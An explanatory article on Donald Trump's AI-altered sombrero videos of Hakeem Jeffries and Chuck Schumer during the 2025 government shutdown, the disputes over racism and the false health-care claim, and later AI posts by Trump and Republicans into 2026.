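# Trump's AI-Generated Sombrero Videos of Hakeem Jeffries in the 2025 Government Shutdown

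## The shutdown talks and the two videos, September and October 2025

On 29 and 30 September 2025, the last two days before the US federal government shut down, President Donald Trump posted two AI-altered videos that put a sombrero and a handlebar moustache on Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic minority leader in the House of Representatives. The first video also showed Jeffries's Senate counterpart, Chuck Schumer, giving a speech he never made. Trump posted both on Truth Social, which his media company owns, and the White House then played them on the screens in its press briefing room. Democrats condemned the videos as racist, and Vice President JD Vance defended them as a joke.

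Synthetic media means any images, sound or video made or altered with generative AI. A deepfake is synthetic media in which a real person appears to say or do something they did not. The White House called its posts memes, which are joke images and clips that people copy and share online.

### The funding dispute

Most federal agencies depend on funding laws that Congress has to renew by midnight on 30 September, when the fiscal year ends. If Congress misses the deadline, the government shuts down, and agencies stop all but essential work and send many staff home. The Congressional Budget Office, which analyses budgets for Congress, estimated that a shutdown could put about 750,000 federal employees on temporary leave, according to States Newsroom's *Fake video of Dem leaders posted by Trump draws fire* (2025).

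Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress, and the House passed a stopgap funding bill on 19 September. Schumer's senators could still block it in the Senate. Trump said that day that "we have 53 Republicans total, and we need 60 votes" (The American Presidency Project, *Remarks at a Document Signing Ceremony and an Exchange With Reporters*, 2025). Jeffries could not block the bill in the House, but he spoke for the party alongside Schumer in the talks.

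Republicans wanted to extend spending at existing levels until 21 November and leave other policies for later. Democrats had two main demands, both about health care. They wanted to renew the enhanced tax credits under the Affordable Care Act (ACA, or Obamacare), which lower the price of private insurance on the act's marketplaces. Congress had introduced the enhanced credits during the Covid-19 pandemic, and they were due to expire at the end of 2025. By some estimates, premiums would then rise by as much as 100%. Democrats also wanted to reverse cuts to Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Republicans had passed those cuts that summer in a tax and spending law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act.

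On 29 September, Trump and Vance met the congressional leaders of both parties, Schumer, Jeffries, House Speaker Mike Johnson and Senate Majority Leader John Thune, in the Oval Office. They talked for more than an hour, according to an Associated Press account carried by Fortune, and reached no deal. It was the first time that term that Trump had brought the four leaders together, and his first official meeting with Jeffries. Johnson had earlier advised Trump to back out of a meeting with the Democrats as a waste of time. By the Democrats' account, Trump mostly listened. Halfway through, red "Trump 2028" hats appeared on his desk. Schumer came away thinking that Trump had not known how far premiums would rise, though Vance doubted this.

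Republicans had by then settled on their explanation for the deadlock. On 28 September, Vance said on Fox News that Democrats were threatening a shutdown to give "hundreds of billions of dollars" of health benefits to "illegal aliens". Vance made much the same accusation after the Oval Office meeting, and Trump repeated it the next morning, as Good Morning America (2025) reported. The first video used AI to make Schumer appear to confess to it.

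Trump had been posting synthetic media for months. Tuquero (2025) reviewed these posts in *The AI president* for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. In February Trump shared "Trump Gaza", a video of a rebuilt Gaza with beach resorts, money falling from the sky and his name in gold on the buildings. In May, less than two weeks after the death of Pope Francis, Trump's account and the White House account on X both posted an image of Trump in papal robes. A July video, 1 minute 26 seconds long (DW, *Fact check*, 2025), showed the arrest of former President Barack Obama. In late September Trump posted, and later deleted, a fake Fox News segment that showed him promoting the "medbed", a bed that conspiracy theorists credit with curing diseases. The White House had already answered criticism of its online style with a post on 11 July that read "Nowhere in the Constitution does it say we can't post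 banger memes". The Obama video had already targeted an opponent, but the 29 September video was new in targeting one whose votes Trump needed that week, Schumer.

### What the videos showed

The first video runs for 35 seconds. It alters real footage of Schumer and Jeffries speaking to reporters outside the White House after the meeting, according to The Daily Beast's *White House's Childish Online Threat Over Shutdown Crisis*. In the altered version, Jeffries stands by silently in a sombrero and moustache while mariachi music plays in the background. An artificial voice imitating Schumer's replaces what he actually said.

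USA Today's *Trump posts deepfake video of Jeffries, Schumer with racist tropes* (2025) gives the fullest text of the speech. The fake Schumer begins by saying that "nobody likes Democrats anymore" and blames the party's "woke" politics, with an obscenity about trans issues. He says that Black voters have deserted the party and Latinos hate it, so it needs new votes and might win over "all these illegal aliens" with free health care. He ends by saying that these immigrants cannot speak English and so will not notice what Democrats are really like, which he describes with another obscenity.

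In his real remarks to reporters that day, Schumer called Trump the ultimate "decision maker", said Trump could avoid a shutdown by accepting some Democratic requests, and acknowledged that large differences remained, according to Maher's CNN report, *Trump posts racist, AI-generated video of Schumer and Jeffries*. Jeffries talked about insurance premiums for more than 20 million Americans.

The added sombrero was easier to detect than the added voice. Nobody was likely to think that Jeffries had worn a cartoon sombrero to the White House. The voice had no such visible sign of fakery, so listeners had to judge it by the words. Those words were so damaging to the speaker that most people would probably have recognised a parody, but the speech also contained a factual claim that the president and vice president were making in earnest at the same time.

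Jeffries soon answered on X and then appeared on *The Last Word*, Lawrence O'Donnell's MSNBC programme, where he called the video "disgusting". The second video begins with a genuine clip from that interview, in which Jeffries criticises the first video. The sombrero and moustache then appear on him again, and a mariachi band plays behind him. According to The Independent, every band member has Trump's face, blue suit and red tie. The Washington Examiner's *Jeffries's criticism of Trump's AI video sparks another video* identified the tune as "El Jarabe Tapatío", a Mexican standard, and counted five Trumps on guitar and trumpet, while The Guardian's *White House plays racist deepfake video of Democratic leaders on loop* (2025) counted four.

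The second video seems to contain no invented speech. The Washington Examiner quotes a sentence from it about protecting health care against "an unprecedented Republican assault", and the same sentence appears in *LEADER JEFFRIES ON MSNBC*, the transcript Jeffries' office published. The first video makes a politician appear to confess to something he never said, while the second uses images and music to ridicule Jeffries as he makes his actual argument.

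Press accounts differ on the order of events. The Guardian dated both videos to Monday 29 September. The Washington Examiner dated the O'Donnell interview to Tuesday. It dated Jeffries's challenge to Trump on the Capitol steps to "say it to my face" to Wednesday, and described it as a reply to the second video.

The Oval Office meeting, the first video and Jeffries' interview with O'Donnell took place on 29 September. The Capitol remark and the second video followed on 30 September, a few hours before funding ran out. Records made at the time establish most of this sequence. In the interview transcript from Jeffries' office, O'Donnell refers to the video that Trump put out "today" and asks how Jeffries can face Trump again "after what he did tonight", which places the interview on the same night as the first video. USA Today quoted the Capitol remark on 30 September and dated it to that day.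 A White House pool report of 1 October, written by one journalist for the whole press corps, describes the second video as posted "last night". The Daily Beast (2025) also dates the interview to Monday and the second video to Tuesday night. Jeffries' challenge to Trump was a response to the first video, and Trump posted the second after Jeffries had made the challenge in public, possibly after hearing it.

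The makers of the videos are unknown. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1214* (2025), an entry on the first video in a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the tool as unidentified and the developers only by category, as makers of deepfake and synthetic audio technology. Trump's other posts offer little guidance, because Tuquero found that some were reposts from other accounts and others had no clear origin, and Trump has sometimes denied making the AI images on his feed. It is also not certain that Trump posted the first video himself. The Associated Press account in Fortune attributes it to "Trump's team", though his press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, has said that he often posts on Truth Social directly.

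### The health-care claim

Federal law already excluded undocumented immigrants from the programmes in dispute. In its check of Vance's statement, PolitiFact (2025) explained that they cannot enrol in Medicaid or in Medicare, the federal programme mainly for older people, and cannot buy insurance on the ACA marketplaces or receive subsidies for it. Some states, including California and Illinois, extend Medicaid coverage regardless of immigration status, but federal law bars them from using federal money for it.

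The one real exception is emergency care. Hospitals must provide it regardless of a patient's immigration status, and a programme called Emergency Medicaid reimburses them for patients who would otherwise qualify for Medicaid. Most of the money goes on childbirth. According to the health research organisation KFF, the programme accounted for less than 1% of all Medicaid spending in the 2023 fiscal year.

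The immigrants affected by the Democratic proposal of 17 September were mainly in the country lawfully. From October 2026, the Republican law of that summer would limit immigrants' eligibility for Medicaid and the Children's Health Insurance Program to lawful permanent residents, certain Cubans and Haitians, and people from three Pacific island states that have agreements with the United States. The same limits would apply to ACA marketplace coverage from January 2027. Refugees and people with asylum would lose access. KFF, working from Congressional Budget Office projections, estimated that 1.4 million lawfully present immigrants would lose their insurance. The Democrats wanted to repeal these changes, along with the wider Medicaid cuts, and return to the earlier rules, which had never covered undocumented immigrants.

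To support the Republican claim, a White House account on X posted screenshots showing that the Democratic bill would repeal a part of the law that included a section headed "alien Medicaid eligibility". But that section dealt with immigrants who had legal status. At a briefing on 1 October, Vance argued that the Biden administration had "waived away illegal immigration status" by granting temporary permission to stay. He was in effect objecting to how these people had obtained legal status. PolitiFact replied that such permission did not bring automatic access to Medicaid. It said that people with Temporary Protected Status, which shields nationals of designated countries from deportation, are not eligible, and that many of those who entered on humanitarian parole have to wait five years.

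Vance had a better argument about hospitals. The Western Journal, a conservative outlet, reported him saying that the government used to pay hospitals for treating "illegal aliens", that the 2025 law had "turned that program off", and that Democrats wanted to turn it back on. Fox News' *Vance breaks down Dem 'talking point' on healthcare for illegal immigrants* cited a federal audit to support the broader concern that federal money reaches undocumented patients, including through emergency care. The law had reduced, but not ended, the payments hospitals could receive for emergency care of immigrants. Repeal would presumably have raised those payments again, so the Democratic bill would have put more federal money into treating people without legal status. But the money goes to hospitals for emergencies they are obliged to treat and does not provide patients with insurance.

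The sums do not support the claim either. The White House gave PolitiFact no source for "hundreds of billions", and according to Good Morning America, Vance said "hundreds of millions of dollars" after the Oval Office meeting, which is a thousand times less. Johnson pointed to the Congressional Budget Office. KFF's analysis of that office's estimates found $131 billion in reduced federal spending, but this came from the provisions on legal immigrants and included no estimate for anyone else.

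PolitiFact rated Vance's statement False. An Associated Press fact check carried by the San Mateo Daily Journal and an ABC News report for Good Morning America also found it false. A person interviewed for NPR's *GOP blames government shutdown on health care for undocumented people. That's false* (2025) called the disputed items "a minuscule part of Medicaid and ACA spending".

The speech in the first video went further than the claim these organisations checked. Vance and Trump accused Democrats of wanting to spend money on undocumented immigrants, and the fake Schumer gave a motive, which was to gain their votes. USA Today pointed out that people in the country illegally cannot vote, and cited Pew figures showing that about half of all US immigrants speak English. A fact-checker can check a statement by Vance against the bill, but the video is harder to correct because it presents its argument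 as an admission by the other side, and because anyone who objects to its accuracy can expect the reply that it was only a joke.

### Reach and official use

By 23 October users had reshared the first video 19,400 times on Truth Social. Tuquero found that this was more than any other AI post by Trump there since the January inauguration. The next most reshared, an image of Trump as a gangster in a pinstripe suit and fedora, had 14,600 reshares. Trump also posted the video on X, where USA Today recorded more than 22.8 million views by 30 September and SAN's *Trump posts AI video falsely showing Schumer, Jeffries denigrating Democrats* gave 23 million. These figures count views rather than separate people, and they include views from people who found the video through critics such as Schumer, who shared it to condemn it.

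Trump had posted the videos on his personal Truth Social and X accounts, but on 1 October, the first day of the shutdown, they were also shown on government premises. Samuels (2025), in *Pool Reports of October 1, 2025*, followed the screens in the White House press briefing room through the day. In the morning they showed a loop of past statements by congressional Democrats about shutdowns, which was also running on the White House website. At around 4:15 p.m., about two hours after Vance and Leavitt finished a press briefing at 2:01 p.m., the screens switched to the two videos, playing on a loop. The sound stopped after about 40 minutes, but the pictures were still running when Samuels sent the day's last report at 6:04 p.m., so the display lasted at least an hour and three quarters. A Reuters photograph published with Nation.Africa's *Trump's AI video targets black Democratic leader, sparking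 racism outcry* (2025) shows the sombrero image on the screens.

That evening, The Daily Beast reported, the official White House account on X reposted Trump's AI video of Jeffries with a caption warning that the sombrero would get "10x bigger" for each day that Democrats kept the government closed. Axios' *Why Trump and Republicans keep sharing videos of Democrats in sombreros* (2025) quoted a White House spokesperson as saying the sombreros would "continue until the Democrats reopen the government". The White House had thus adopted the president's videos as part of its case in the funding dispute. Other government messages made the same case more plainly. Megerian (2025), in *The government is shut down but Trump's social media feed is working*, described pop-up messages on agency websites that blamed "the Radical Left", and automatic replies from the White House press office that blamed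 slow answers on the "Democrat Shutdown".

Early polls suggest that the public was not persuaded. In a one-day *Washington Post* poll on 1 October, 47% of Americans mainly blamed Trump and congressional Republicans for the shutdown, and 30% mainly blamed congressional Democrats. In an NPR/PBS News/Marist poll from the same week, 38% blamed Republicans, 27% blamed Democrats and 31% blamed both. Neither result isolates the effect of the videos, which were a small part of the argument about blame.

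The shutdown began just after midnight on 1 October, when funding lapsed, and lasted until 12 November. The White House counted 43 days in the title of a video listed on its *Shame on Democrats* (2025).

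## The charge of racism and the replies to it

### Jeffries' replies

Jeffries first answered on X, on the night of 29 September. The Daily Beast reports that he began with "Bigotry will get you nowhere", followed by slogans about saving health care. He then posted a photograph of Trump with Jeffrey Epstein, the late financier and sex offender who had once been Trump's friend, captioned "This is real". The Independent described the photograph as genuine. Trump had used fake footage to embarrass Jeffries, who replied with a real picture that embarrassed Trump. But Epstein had nothing to do with the shutdown, so the post was more a counter-attack than a correction.

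On MSNBC that night, Lawrence O'Donnell asked whether the photograph would be his full reply. Jeffries said he and Schumer would have more to say, then called the video "a malignant distraction" by people determined to take health care away. According to his office's transcript, he spent a few sentences on the video and most of the interview on Medicaid, hospital closures and insurance premiums. He also rebutted the fake speech's claim about health care for undocumented immigrants.

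Jeffries's language was more personal the next day, at a rally with House Democrats on the Capitol steps. He told Trump not to "cop out through a racist and fake AI video" and to "say it to my face" the next time they were in the Oval Office together. He was objecting to both the stereotype and the fabrication.

The second video turned Jeffries's MSNBC rebuke against him, and any further protest on camera could be used in a third. The New York Sun's *Sombrero Shutdown Strategy Emerges as GOP Mocks Democrats With Mariachi Memes*, an article sympathetic to the posts, compared the exchange to playground teasing, in which a child who shows hurt gets teased more. Joking back did not stop the mockery either. When Democrats posted a video of animated cats explaining the shutdown, the Republican Party's account replied with a picture of one of the cats in a sombrero and moustache.

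Staying silent also had a drawback, because it would have left unanswered a clip with more than 20 million views that gave a false account of the Democrats' bill. The second video did carry some of Jeffries' message, since viewers could still hear him say "Bigotry will get you nowhere", according to The Daily Beast's *Top Democrat Spills on ‘Strangest’ Moment at Donald Trump Meeting*. An aide to the Congressional Hispanic Caucus told Axios that Republicans should keep posting because the memes showed Americans "who they are".

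Jeffries soon said less about the videos. At a press briefing on 1 October, he attacked Republicans over the shutdown without mentioning the videos (Pereira, 2025, *Vance laughs off criticism of Trump's deepfake Jeffries video*). Later that week, according to Mascaro (2025) in *During a White House meeting, Hakeem Jeffries spotted a ‘Trump 2028’ hat*, he used a Latin phrase from his years as a lawyer, *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself".

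### The case that the videos were racist

On 30 September the chairs of seven Democratic caucuses in Congress condemned the first video. Adriano Espaillat of New York, chair of the Congressional Hispanic Caucus, called it a "deepfake racist meme" that was "not funny at all", least of all for sick people who needed care. Not all of his colleagues made the same charge. In the remarks that States Newsroom quoted, Yvette Clarke of the Congressional Black Caucus spoke of "juvenile behavior", and Teresa Leger Fernández of the Democratic Women's Caucus compared Trump to a six-year-old having a tantrum. Representative Grace Meng called the post childish. These complaints concerned a president's conduct during a negotiation and would also have applied to a video with no ethnic content.

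Representative Madeleine Dean of Pennsylvania confronted House Speaker Mike Johnson in front of reporters that day, calling the post bigoted and racist and telling him to condemn it. When Johnson questioned whether it was racist, she asked how he could fail to see racism in putting "a sombrero on a Black man" who led the House Democrats. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Rep. Madeleine Dean confronts House Speaker Mike Johnson about Trump sombrero post* has the fullest account of the exchange.

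Latino organisations objected to the hat itself. Juan Proaño, chief executive of the League of United Latin American Citizens (LULAC), told Axios that the sombrero has a "prideful" place in Mexican culture, but that Americans have long used it "to paint Mexicans as lazy". He cited cartoons of men asleep under their hats and of Mexican bandits. LULAC and five other groups, including UnidosUS and the Hispanic Federation, issued a joint statement demanding that Trump apologise to Latinos, Jeffries and Schumer. In *Latino Organizations Denounce President Trump’s Hateful AI-Driven Attacks on Our Communities*, Voto Latino introduced the statement by accusing Trump of painting all Latinos as "illegal aliens".

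Peter Loge, who directs a project on ethics in political communication at George Washington University, said in a comment quoted in The Fulcrum's *Trump’s Deepfake Isn’t Just Offensive* that the video used Mexican stereotypes, equated Mexicans with undocumented immigrants, and "put down the intelligence of Black and Latino voters". The hat, the music and the speech readily support the first two criticisms. The third is more doubtful. In a Republican joke, the lines about Black and Latino voters turning against the Democrats are closer to praise for their judgement. The fake Schumer describes immigrants as easy to fool, and adds that they will hate Democrats too once they learn English. The speech insults immigrants and Democrats more clearly than it insults Black or Latino citizens, though it treats both groups as blocs of votes that a party can lose and replace.

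It is harder to establish how far Jeffries' own race mattered. He is Black, and Nation.Africa noted that his mother's family has roots in Cape Verde, so the costume referred to nothing in his background. It associated him with immigrants. A White House spokeswoman, Abigail Jackson, later made the same association when she said that he would "put illegal aliens before hardworking Americans". In the first video, Schumer, who is white, delivers the whole speech about immigrants and wears no hat. That is some evidence that the maker thought the costume funnier on a Black man, but another, innocent explanation is that Jeffries stands silent and needed a visual joke, while Schumer already had the fake speech.

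In the Fulcrum article, Hugo Balta went further and called the video an attack on "the very idea of Black leadership". He based part of his argument on the claim that Trump had digitally forced Jeffries to praise him, but the second video contains no such praise.

### The Republican defence

Republicans called the first video a joke. On the evening Trump posted it, CNN's Kaitlan Collins asked Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas whether it was appropriate. Marshall said it was "said in jest" and compared Trump's handling of the press to a boy teasing a dog with a flashlight, according to The Daily Beast's *CNN Host Confronts MAGA Senator With Trump’s Deranged AI Video*. Senator Eric Schmitt of Missouri told SAN that the video was "hilarious" and that people took such things too seriously. In a statement to TheWrap, published in *Hakeem Jeffries Slams Trump’s ‘Racist and Fake’ AI Clip*, Jackson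 accused critics of "feigning outrage over a perfect meme".

Vance gave the fullest defence at the White House briefing on 1 October. He said the video was funny, that "the president's joking and we're having a good time", and that the administration could negotiate in good faith while making fun of the Democrats and their positions. On the charge of racism he said, "I honestly don't even know what that means", and asked whether Jeffries was "a Mexican-American that is offended by having a sombrero meme". Laughing, he made Jeffries a "solemn promise" that the memes would stop if he helped to reopen the government. Vance also mocked ABC News and CNN for labelling the image as AI-generated, saying no one would believe that Jeffries had come to the White House in a sombrero and a curly animated moustache.

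At the same briefing, Leavitt answered a question about the medbed video that Trump had posted and deleted. She said that Trump "likes to share memes" and that she found it refreshing to have a president who was "so open and honest", as PBS NewsHour's *Vance addresses shutdown outlook, plays down Trump meme video of Jeffries* (2025) reported.

Johnson was less comfortable with the post. He told Dean that it "wasn't my style", but said on CNN later that day that Trump had meant it as a joke and that he disagreed with her view of it. By 2 October he was calling the memes "games" and "sideshows". *Mike Johnson offers advice to 'friend' Hakeem Jeffries* (Baragona, 2025) quotes him as saying, "To my friend Hakeem, man, just ignore it". His comment about style was the closest any of these Republicans came to criticism, and it concerned taste. His advice was probably good tactics, but it left it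 to Jeffries to end the matter, when Johnson could have asked the president to stop.

Other Republicans joined in. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who is Hispanic, posted a video that put sombreros and moustaches on the 44 Senate Democrats who had voted against the funding bill. He set it to a parody of "Macarena", a 1990s hit by a Spanish duo. Representative Anna Paulina Luna made a picture of Vance in a sombrero, which he shared, according to The Daily Beast's *MAGA Goes Full Sombrero as Dems Blast ‘Deeply Unserious’ Memes*.

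Semafor's *As Jeffries makes a shutdown play, Trump asks* (2025) reported that Trump kept sharing the videos but avoided saying Jeffries' name in public. On 7 October Trump complained that he did not know whom to speak to because Democrats had "no leadership", and he named Schumer and several others but not Jeffries. A senior White House official told Semafor that Jeffries "doesn't even cross our minds at all". That is hard to believe, because the White House had shown videos of him on its own screens and promised more. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, said instead that Trump could not remember the name.

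### Does the joke answer the charge?

Marshall and Vance both said that the target was the Democrats' policy. That explains a joke about health care, or even one about immigrants, given what Republicans were saying about the bill, but not the sombrero. Marshall complained that the Democrats wanted $1.5 trillion, which a cartoonist could draw without Mexican dress. The hat works as a comment on benefits for undocumented immigrants only if the audience already takes a Mexican to stand for an undocumented immigrant, which is the stereotype that Loge and the Latino organisations objected to. The hat was also a poor fit for the bill, which mainly concerned immigrants with legal status.

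The later memes slightly strengthen the defence, because it was harder to argue that the joke depended on a Black target once Cruz had put the hat on 44 senators and Vance had shared a picture of himself in one. But both came after the complaints, so they are weak evidence of why the first video gave the hat to Jeffries alone. They also don't address Proaño's objection, which is about what the costume implies about Mexicans, whoever wears it. No one organisation can speak for all Latinos, and Cruz's participation shows that Hispanic politicians disagreed about the joke, but not that the caricature was harmless.

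Vance asked whether Jeffries was Mexican-American, as if only a member of the mocked group could object to the mockery. Jeffries replied to CNN that the video was "a xenophobic stereotype" and that many Latino organisations had denounced it for that reason.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether "racist" describes a person's beliefs and motives or what an image conveys about a group. On the first view, it matters a great deal whether Trump was joking, and outsiders cannot easily prove what he felt. On the second, a joke can be racist whatever its author intended. Loge took the second view: "Whether or not it's satirical, it's still racist." That test is more useful for a public post, because viewers can see the image but not the motive. Even on the first view, joking is a weaker defense than Vance suggested, since people often use jokes to belittle. Vance said openly that the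 aim was to make fun of Democrats, and his promise to end the memes implied that Jeffries would want them to stop. The offer was itself a joke, but it used ridicule to pressure Jeffries. He had little power to comply, because the funding bill was stuck in the Senate, where he had no vote.

The joke defence is weakest against Jeffries' second complaint, that the video was fake. Vance's point about the hat did not apply to Schumer's voice. Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut was referring to the voice when he condemned the use of AI "to distort a colleague's position". Collins had pressed Marshall on the same point. When he said that Trump was calling the Democrats' offer ridiculous, she replied that this was not what the clip said. A parody can exaggerate a position that an opponent really holds, but this clip made Schumer appear to confess to a plan he had never proposed. Jackson's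 statement to TheWrap shows the difficulty, because she defended the clip as a meme while seriously accusing Democrats of demanding "free health care for illegal aliens".

### Jeffries' position in February 2026

In early February 2026, after a racist clip of Barack and Michelle Obama appeared on Trump's account, Jeffries dropped his usual restraint and responded on Instagram with an obscenity aimed at Trump and the words "vile" and "racist", as TheGrio's *‘I didn’t make a mistake’* (2026) reported. On 7 February, Eugene Daniels of MS NOW (formerly MSNBC) asked him whether Trump was a racist. Jeffries called the clip "a racist video" and said Trump was jealous of the Obamas, but did not answer the question. When Daniels asked again, Jeffries said that if Trump was not a racist, he was "certainly doing the best job that he can trying to convince us otherwise", and had been for decades. Jeffries's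 office published the exchange in *LEADER JEFFRIES ON MS NOW* (2026).

Jeffries had taken the same approach to the sombrero videos, calling the posts racist without commenting on Trump's beliefs. That is easier to defend than a claim about his beliefs, because anyone can look at a post. The White House did not acknowledge the distinction. Later that month it included Jeffries in a list of Democrats who it said had frequently called Trump a racist, citing as its example a 2017 remark, "racial arsonist", according to The Washington Times (2026).

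By then Jeffries was in another funding dispute with the administration, over the Department of Homeland Security. He told MS NOW that he had not spoken to Trump or anyone senior at the White House since the year began.

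## AI media from the president and his party after the videos

### How many posts

On 23 October 2025, three weeks into the shutdown, Tuquero counted 36 posts using AI on Trump's Truth Social account since his January inauguration. Of these, 21 glorified Trump or his administration, 12 attacked opponents and three illustrated a policy argument. The White House account on X had published at least 14 more. The New York Times' *How Trump Is Using Fake Imagery* (2025) counted more posts on Truth Social, at least 62, because its count began in late 2022 and so included the 2024 campaign.

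The pace had picked up that autumn. Fifteen of the 36 posts Tuquero counted came after 2 September, in about seven weeks. It then seems to have slowed before rising steeply. The Irish Times' *Inside Donald Trump's AI slopaganda machine* (2026), which carries a Financial Times analysis, reports at least 75 AI posts on the account from January to late May 2026. Ten of them came in the first three months of the year, eight in April and 57 in the first three weeks of May. The Financial Times used a conservative method that probably missed some posts, and neither count covers the last weeks of 2025, so the winter lull may be partly due to how the posts were counted. The jump in May is too large to explain that way. AI posts made up less than 3% of the more than 2,700 posts Trump's account published in the same period.

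For the rest of 2026, the evidence comes from reports of individual bursts of posting. On 26 July, Trump posted more than 40 AI images in a few hours, according to Raw Story's *Trump's 'insane' AI image posting spree alarms onlookers* (2026). That was more than Tuquero had found in nine months. Over the Labor Day weekend in early September, Gilmour counted more than 37 posts in several hours, many of them AI pictures of Trump with historical figures or in outer space (*Trump's Jaw-Dropping Labor Day Weekend Posting Blitz*, 2026).

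Michigan Public's *Trump's Truth Social lays bare narrow obsessions of an extremely online president* (2026) found that just under a quarter of Trump's posts from January to April were reshares from other social media, many of them made by amateurs or AI. Near the end of his first term, the videos he posted came mostly from Fox News, similar outlets and the White House. His aide Natalie Harp reportedly brings him drafts to approve and then posts them, according to Raw Story's *Trump's winning 2024 tactic is now the habit that could sink him* (2026). It remains unclear how much of the feed Trump posts himself.

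### The sombrero after 1 October

Vance had promised that the sombrero memes would stop if Jeffries helped reopen the government, and the White House kept using them while the shutdown lasted. Its first post on Bluesky reused the picture of Jeffries in the hat (Fox News' *Vance responds to Jeffries' claim sombrero meme is 'racist'*). At the end of October, its X account posted a Halloween graphic that offered a choice between Trump and Vance on one side and Jeffries and Schumer on the other, with Jeffries again in a sombrero (Atlanta Black Star's *Trump's White House hits new low with tone deaf meme* (2025)).

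A more elaborate version of the joke appeared on whitehouse.gov in early November, as a parody MySpace profile called "MySafeSpace". The page blamed the two Democratic leaders for the shutdown, according to an NBC News report quoted in beSpacific's *White House launches MySpace page mocking Democratic leaders over shutdown*. It had a background pattern of sombreros, played Mexican music and showed a picture of Jeffries in the hat at the top. Asia Business Daily's *Images and Texts Criticizing Democratic Policies and Leadership Posted* describes how the page also repeated the claim about free health care for "illegal immigrants", which is false.

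Within hours of the government reopening on 12 November, the White House posted a compilation of the memes, set to Sarah McLachlan's ballad "I Will Remember You" and captioned "RIP DEMOCRAT SHUTDOWN", according to MEAWW's *10 memes trolling Democrats as White House brings out the sombrero again* (2025). The White House's *NETWORK ERROR* (2025) page, in its official video library, lists the clip at 34 seconds. A White House spokesperson had told Axios that the sombreros would last until Democrats reopened the government, and a group of Senate Democrats supplied the missing votes. Vance could still say that Jeffries himself never met the condition, since he voted against the bill that ended the shutdown.

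The sombrero largely disappeared after that farewell. By mid-December the White House had taken down the parody page and left a notice that it had "served its purpose…for now". Press accounts of Trump's 2026 posts mention no new sombreros, but he continued to mock Jeffries. In May he posted an AI image of Jeffries's congressional district as a slum, along with one of Barack Obama and Joe Biden bathing in sewage, according to Mediaite's *Trump Has Averaged a Whopping 19 Truth Social Posts a Day* (2026).

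### More invented footage, and a fighter jet

In mid-October, less than three weeks after the first video, the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's campaign arm for Senate races, posted a deepfake of Schumer saying of the shutdown, "Every day gets better for us." Schumer had said this to the news outlet Punchbowl News while explaining how his party had prepared to make health care the central issue. The committee left out the explanation and used fabricated footage. Its video was less of a fabrication than the first, in which his whole speech was fake, but it was harder to spot because the words were real and there was no mariachi music.

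In November the campaign of Mike Collins, a Republican running for the Senate in Georgia, released a deepfake that put invented words in the mouth of the Democratic incumbent, Jon Ossoff. In it, Ossoff defends his shutdown vote by saying that he could never say no to Schumer. As in Trump's first video, an opponent appears to confess to the motive that Republicans attribute to him. The following June a conservative group, Citizens for Sanity, aired an advertisement in Texas with a deepfake of the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico wearing a dress and singing about transgender children. The advertisement did not disclose its use of AI.

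On 18 October 2025, the day of the nationwide "No Kings" protests against his presidency, Trump posted his next widely noticed video, which showed him flying a fighter jet over American cities and dumping excrement on the crowds. After mocking two party leaders during a negotiation in the sombrero videos, he was now mocking citizens for demonstrating. Johnson, who had been lukewarm about the first sombrero video, fully defended this one, saying "He is using satire to make a point," as Tuquero reports.

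### Two deletions, February and April 2026

On 5 February 2026 Trump's account posted a video that made false claims about fraud in the 2020 election and ended with about two seconds of AI footage showing Barack and Michelle Obama as apes. Leavitt at first dismissed the criticism as "fake outrage", much as her colleague had answered critics of the sombrero video. This time Republicans also objected. Senator Tim Scott of South Carolina, who is Black, called the clip "the most racist" thing he had seen from the White House, and Senator Roger Wicker of Mississippi called it "totally unacceptable" and asked Trump to apologise. The Independent's *Far more Americans believe Trump is racist than not, poll finds* reports that the video came down hours after Leavitt's statement and that an official said a staffer had posted it "erroneously".

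Trump did not apologise, saying he "didn't see the whole thing" and "didn't make a mistake". Blaming a staffer fits poorly with the White House's statement to the Financial Times in May that Trump uses Truth Social to communicate "directly and authentically" with the public.

In April, Trump posted an image of himself as a Jesus-like figure healing a sick man. Some of his most prominent allies on the religious right objected, and the image was gone within hours. Trump said he had thought it showed him as a doctor. Boak (2026) noted in the Associated Press report *Trump posts AI superhero memes as low approval on the economy* that the figure wore Biblical robes and had light coming from his hands.

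Both deletions followed public criticism from people Trump relies on. Democrats and Latino organisations had condemned the sombrero videos at least as loudly, but no leading Republican had gone further than Johnson's remark about style, and Trump left them up. There is also no report that he withdrew the fighter-jet video. A year before the Jesus image, when a reporter told him that some Catholics disliked the picture of him as pope, he answered, "They can't take a joke?" The two deletions suggest that objections from Republican politicians and religious allies were what effectively limited these posts in 2026. However, two cases are limited evidence, and Trump had also deleted the "medbed" video in September 2025 without any comparable revolt in his party.

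### War, superheroes and a borrowed voice

The United States was at war with Iran in 2026, and Trump's AI posts increasingly showed military force. In August he posted an AI video of Kharg Island, the terminal for most of Iran's oil exports, being destroyed. US officials said no such attack had taken place. Salon's *GIVE THEM NIGHTMARES* reports that Vance later described the post as "sending a message" to Iran.

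That is very different from Vance's defence of the sombrero, when he laughed at the idea that anyone might believe the picture. His defence relied on everyone knowing the picture was fake, but a threat works only if the other side takes it seriously. In the middle of a real war, viewers had good reason to think that a president's video of a bombed oil terminal showed a real event. The video had more potential than any other post in this period to mislead people about something urgent.

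The Labor Day posts were more plainly fantasy. They showed Trump walking through a darkened Washington with red-eyed robot soldiers under the words "THEY WILL NEVER SLEEP AGAIN", meeting George Washington, and bombarding an enemy fleet from a warship. In one video, Trump wore a hockey jersey, beat the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, with a stick and called him "governor", a reference to Trump's talk of making Canada a US state. The official White House account posted a video of Trump as the superhero Green Lantern, conjuring a border wall and factories. Boak reports that government staff now sometimes make such material as part of official messaging, including a Tetris knock-off called "Build the Wall". Kaelan Dorr of the White House communications team wrote that "the memes will continue".

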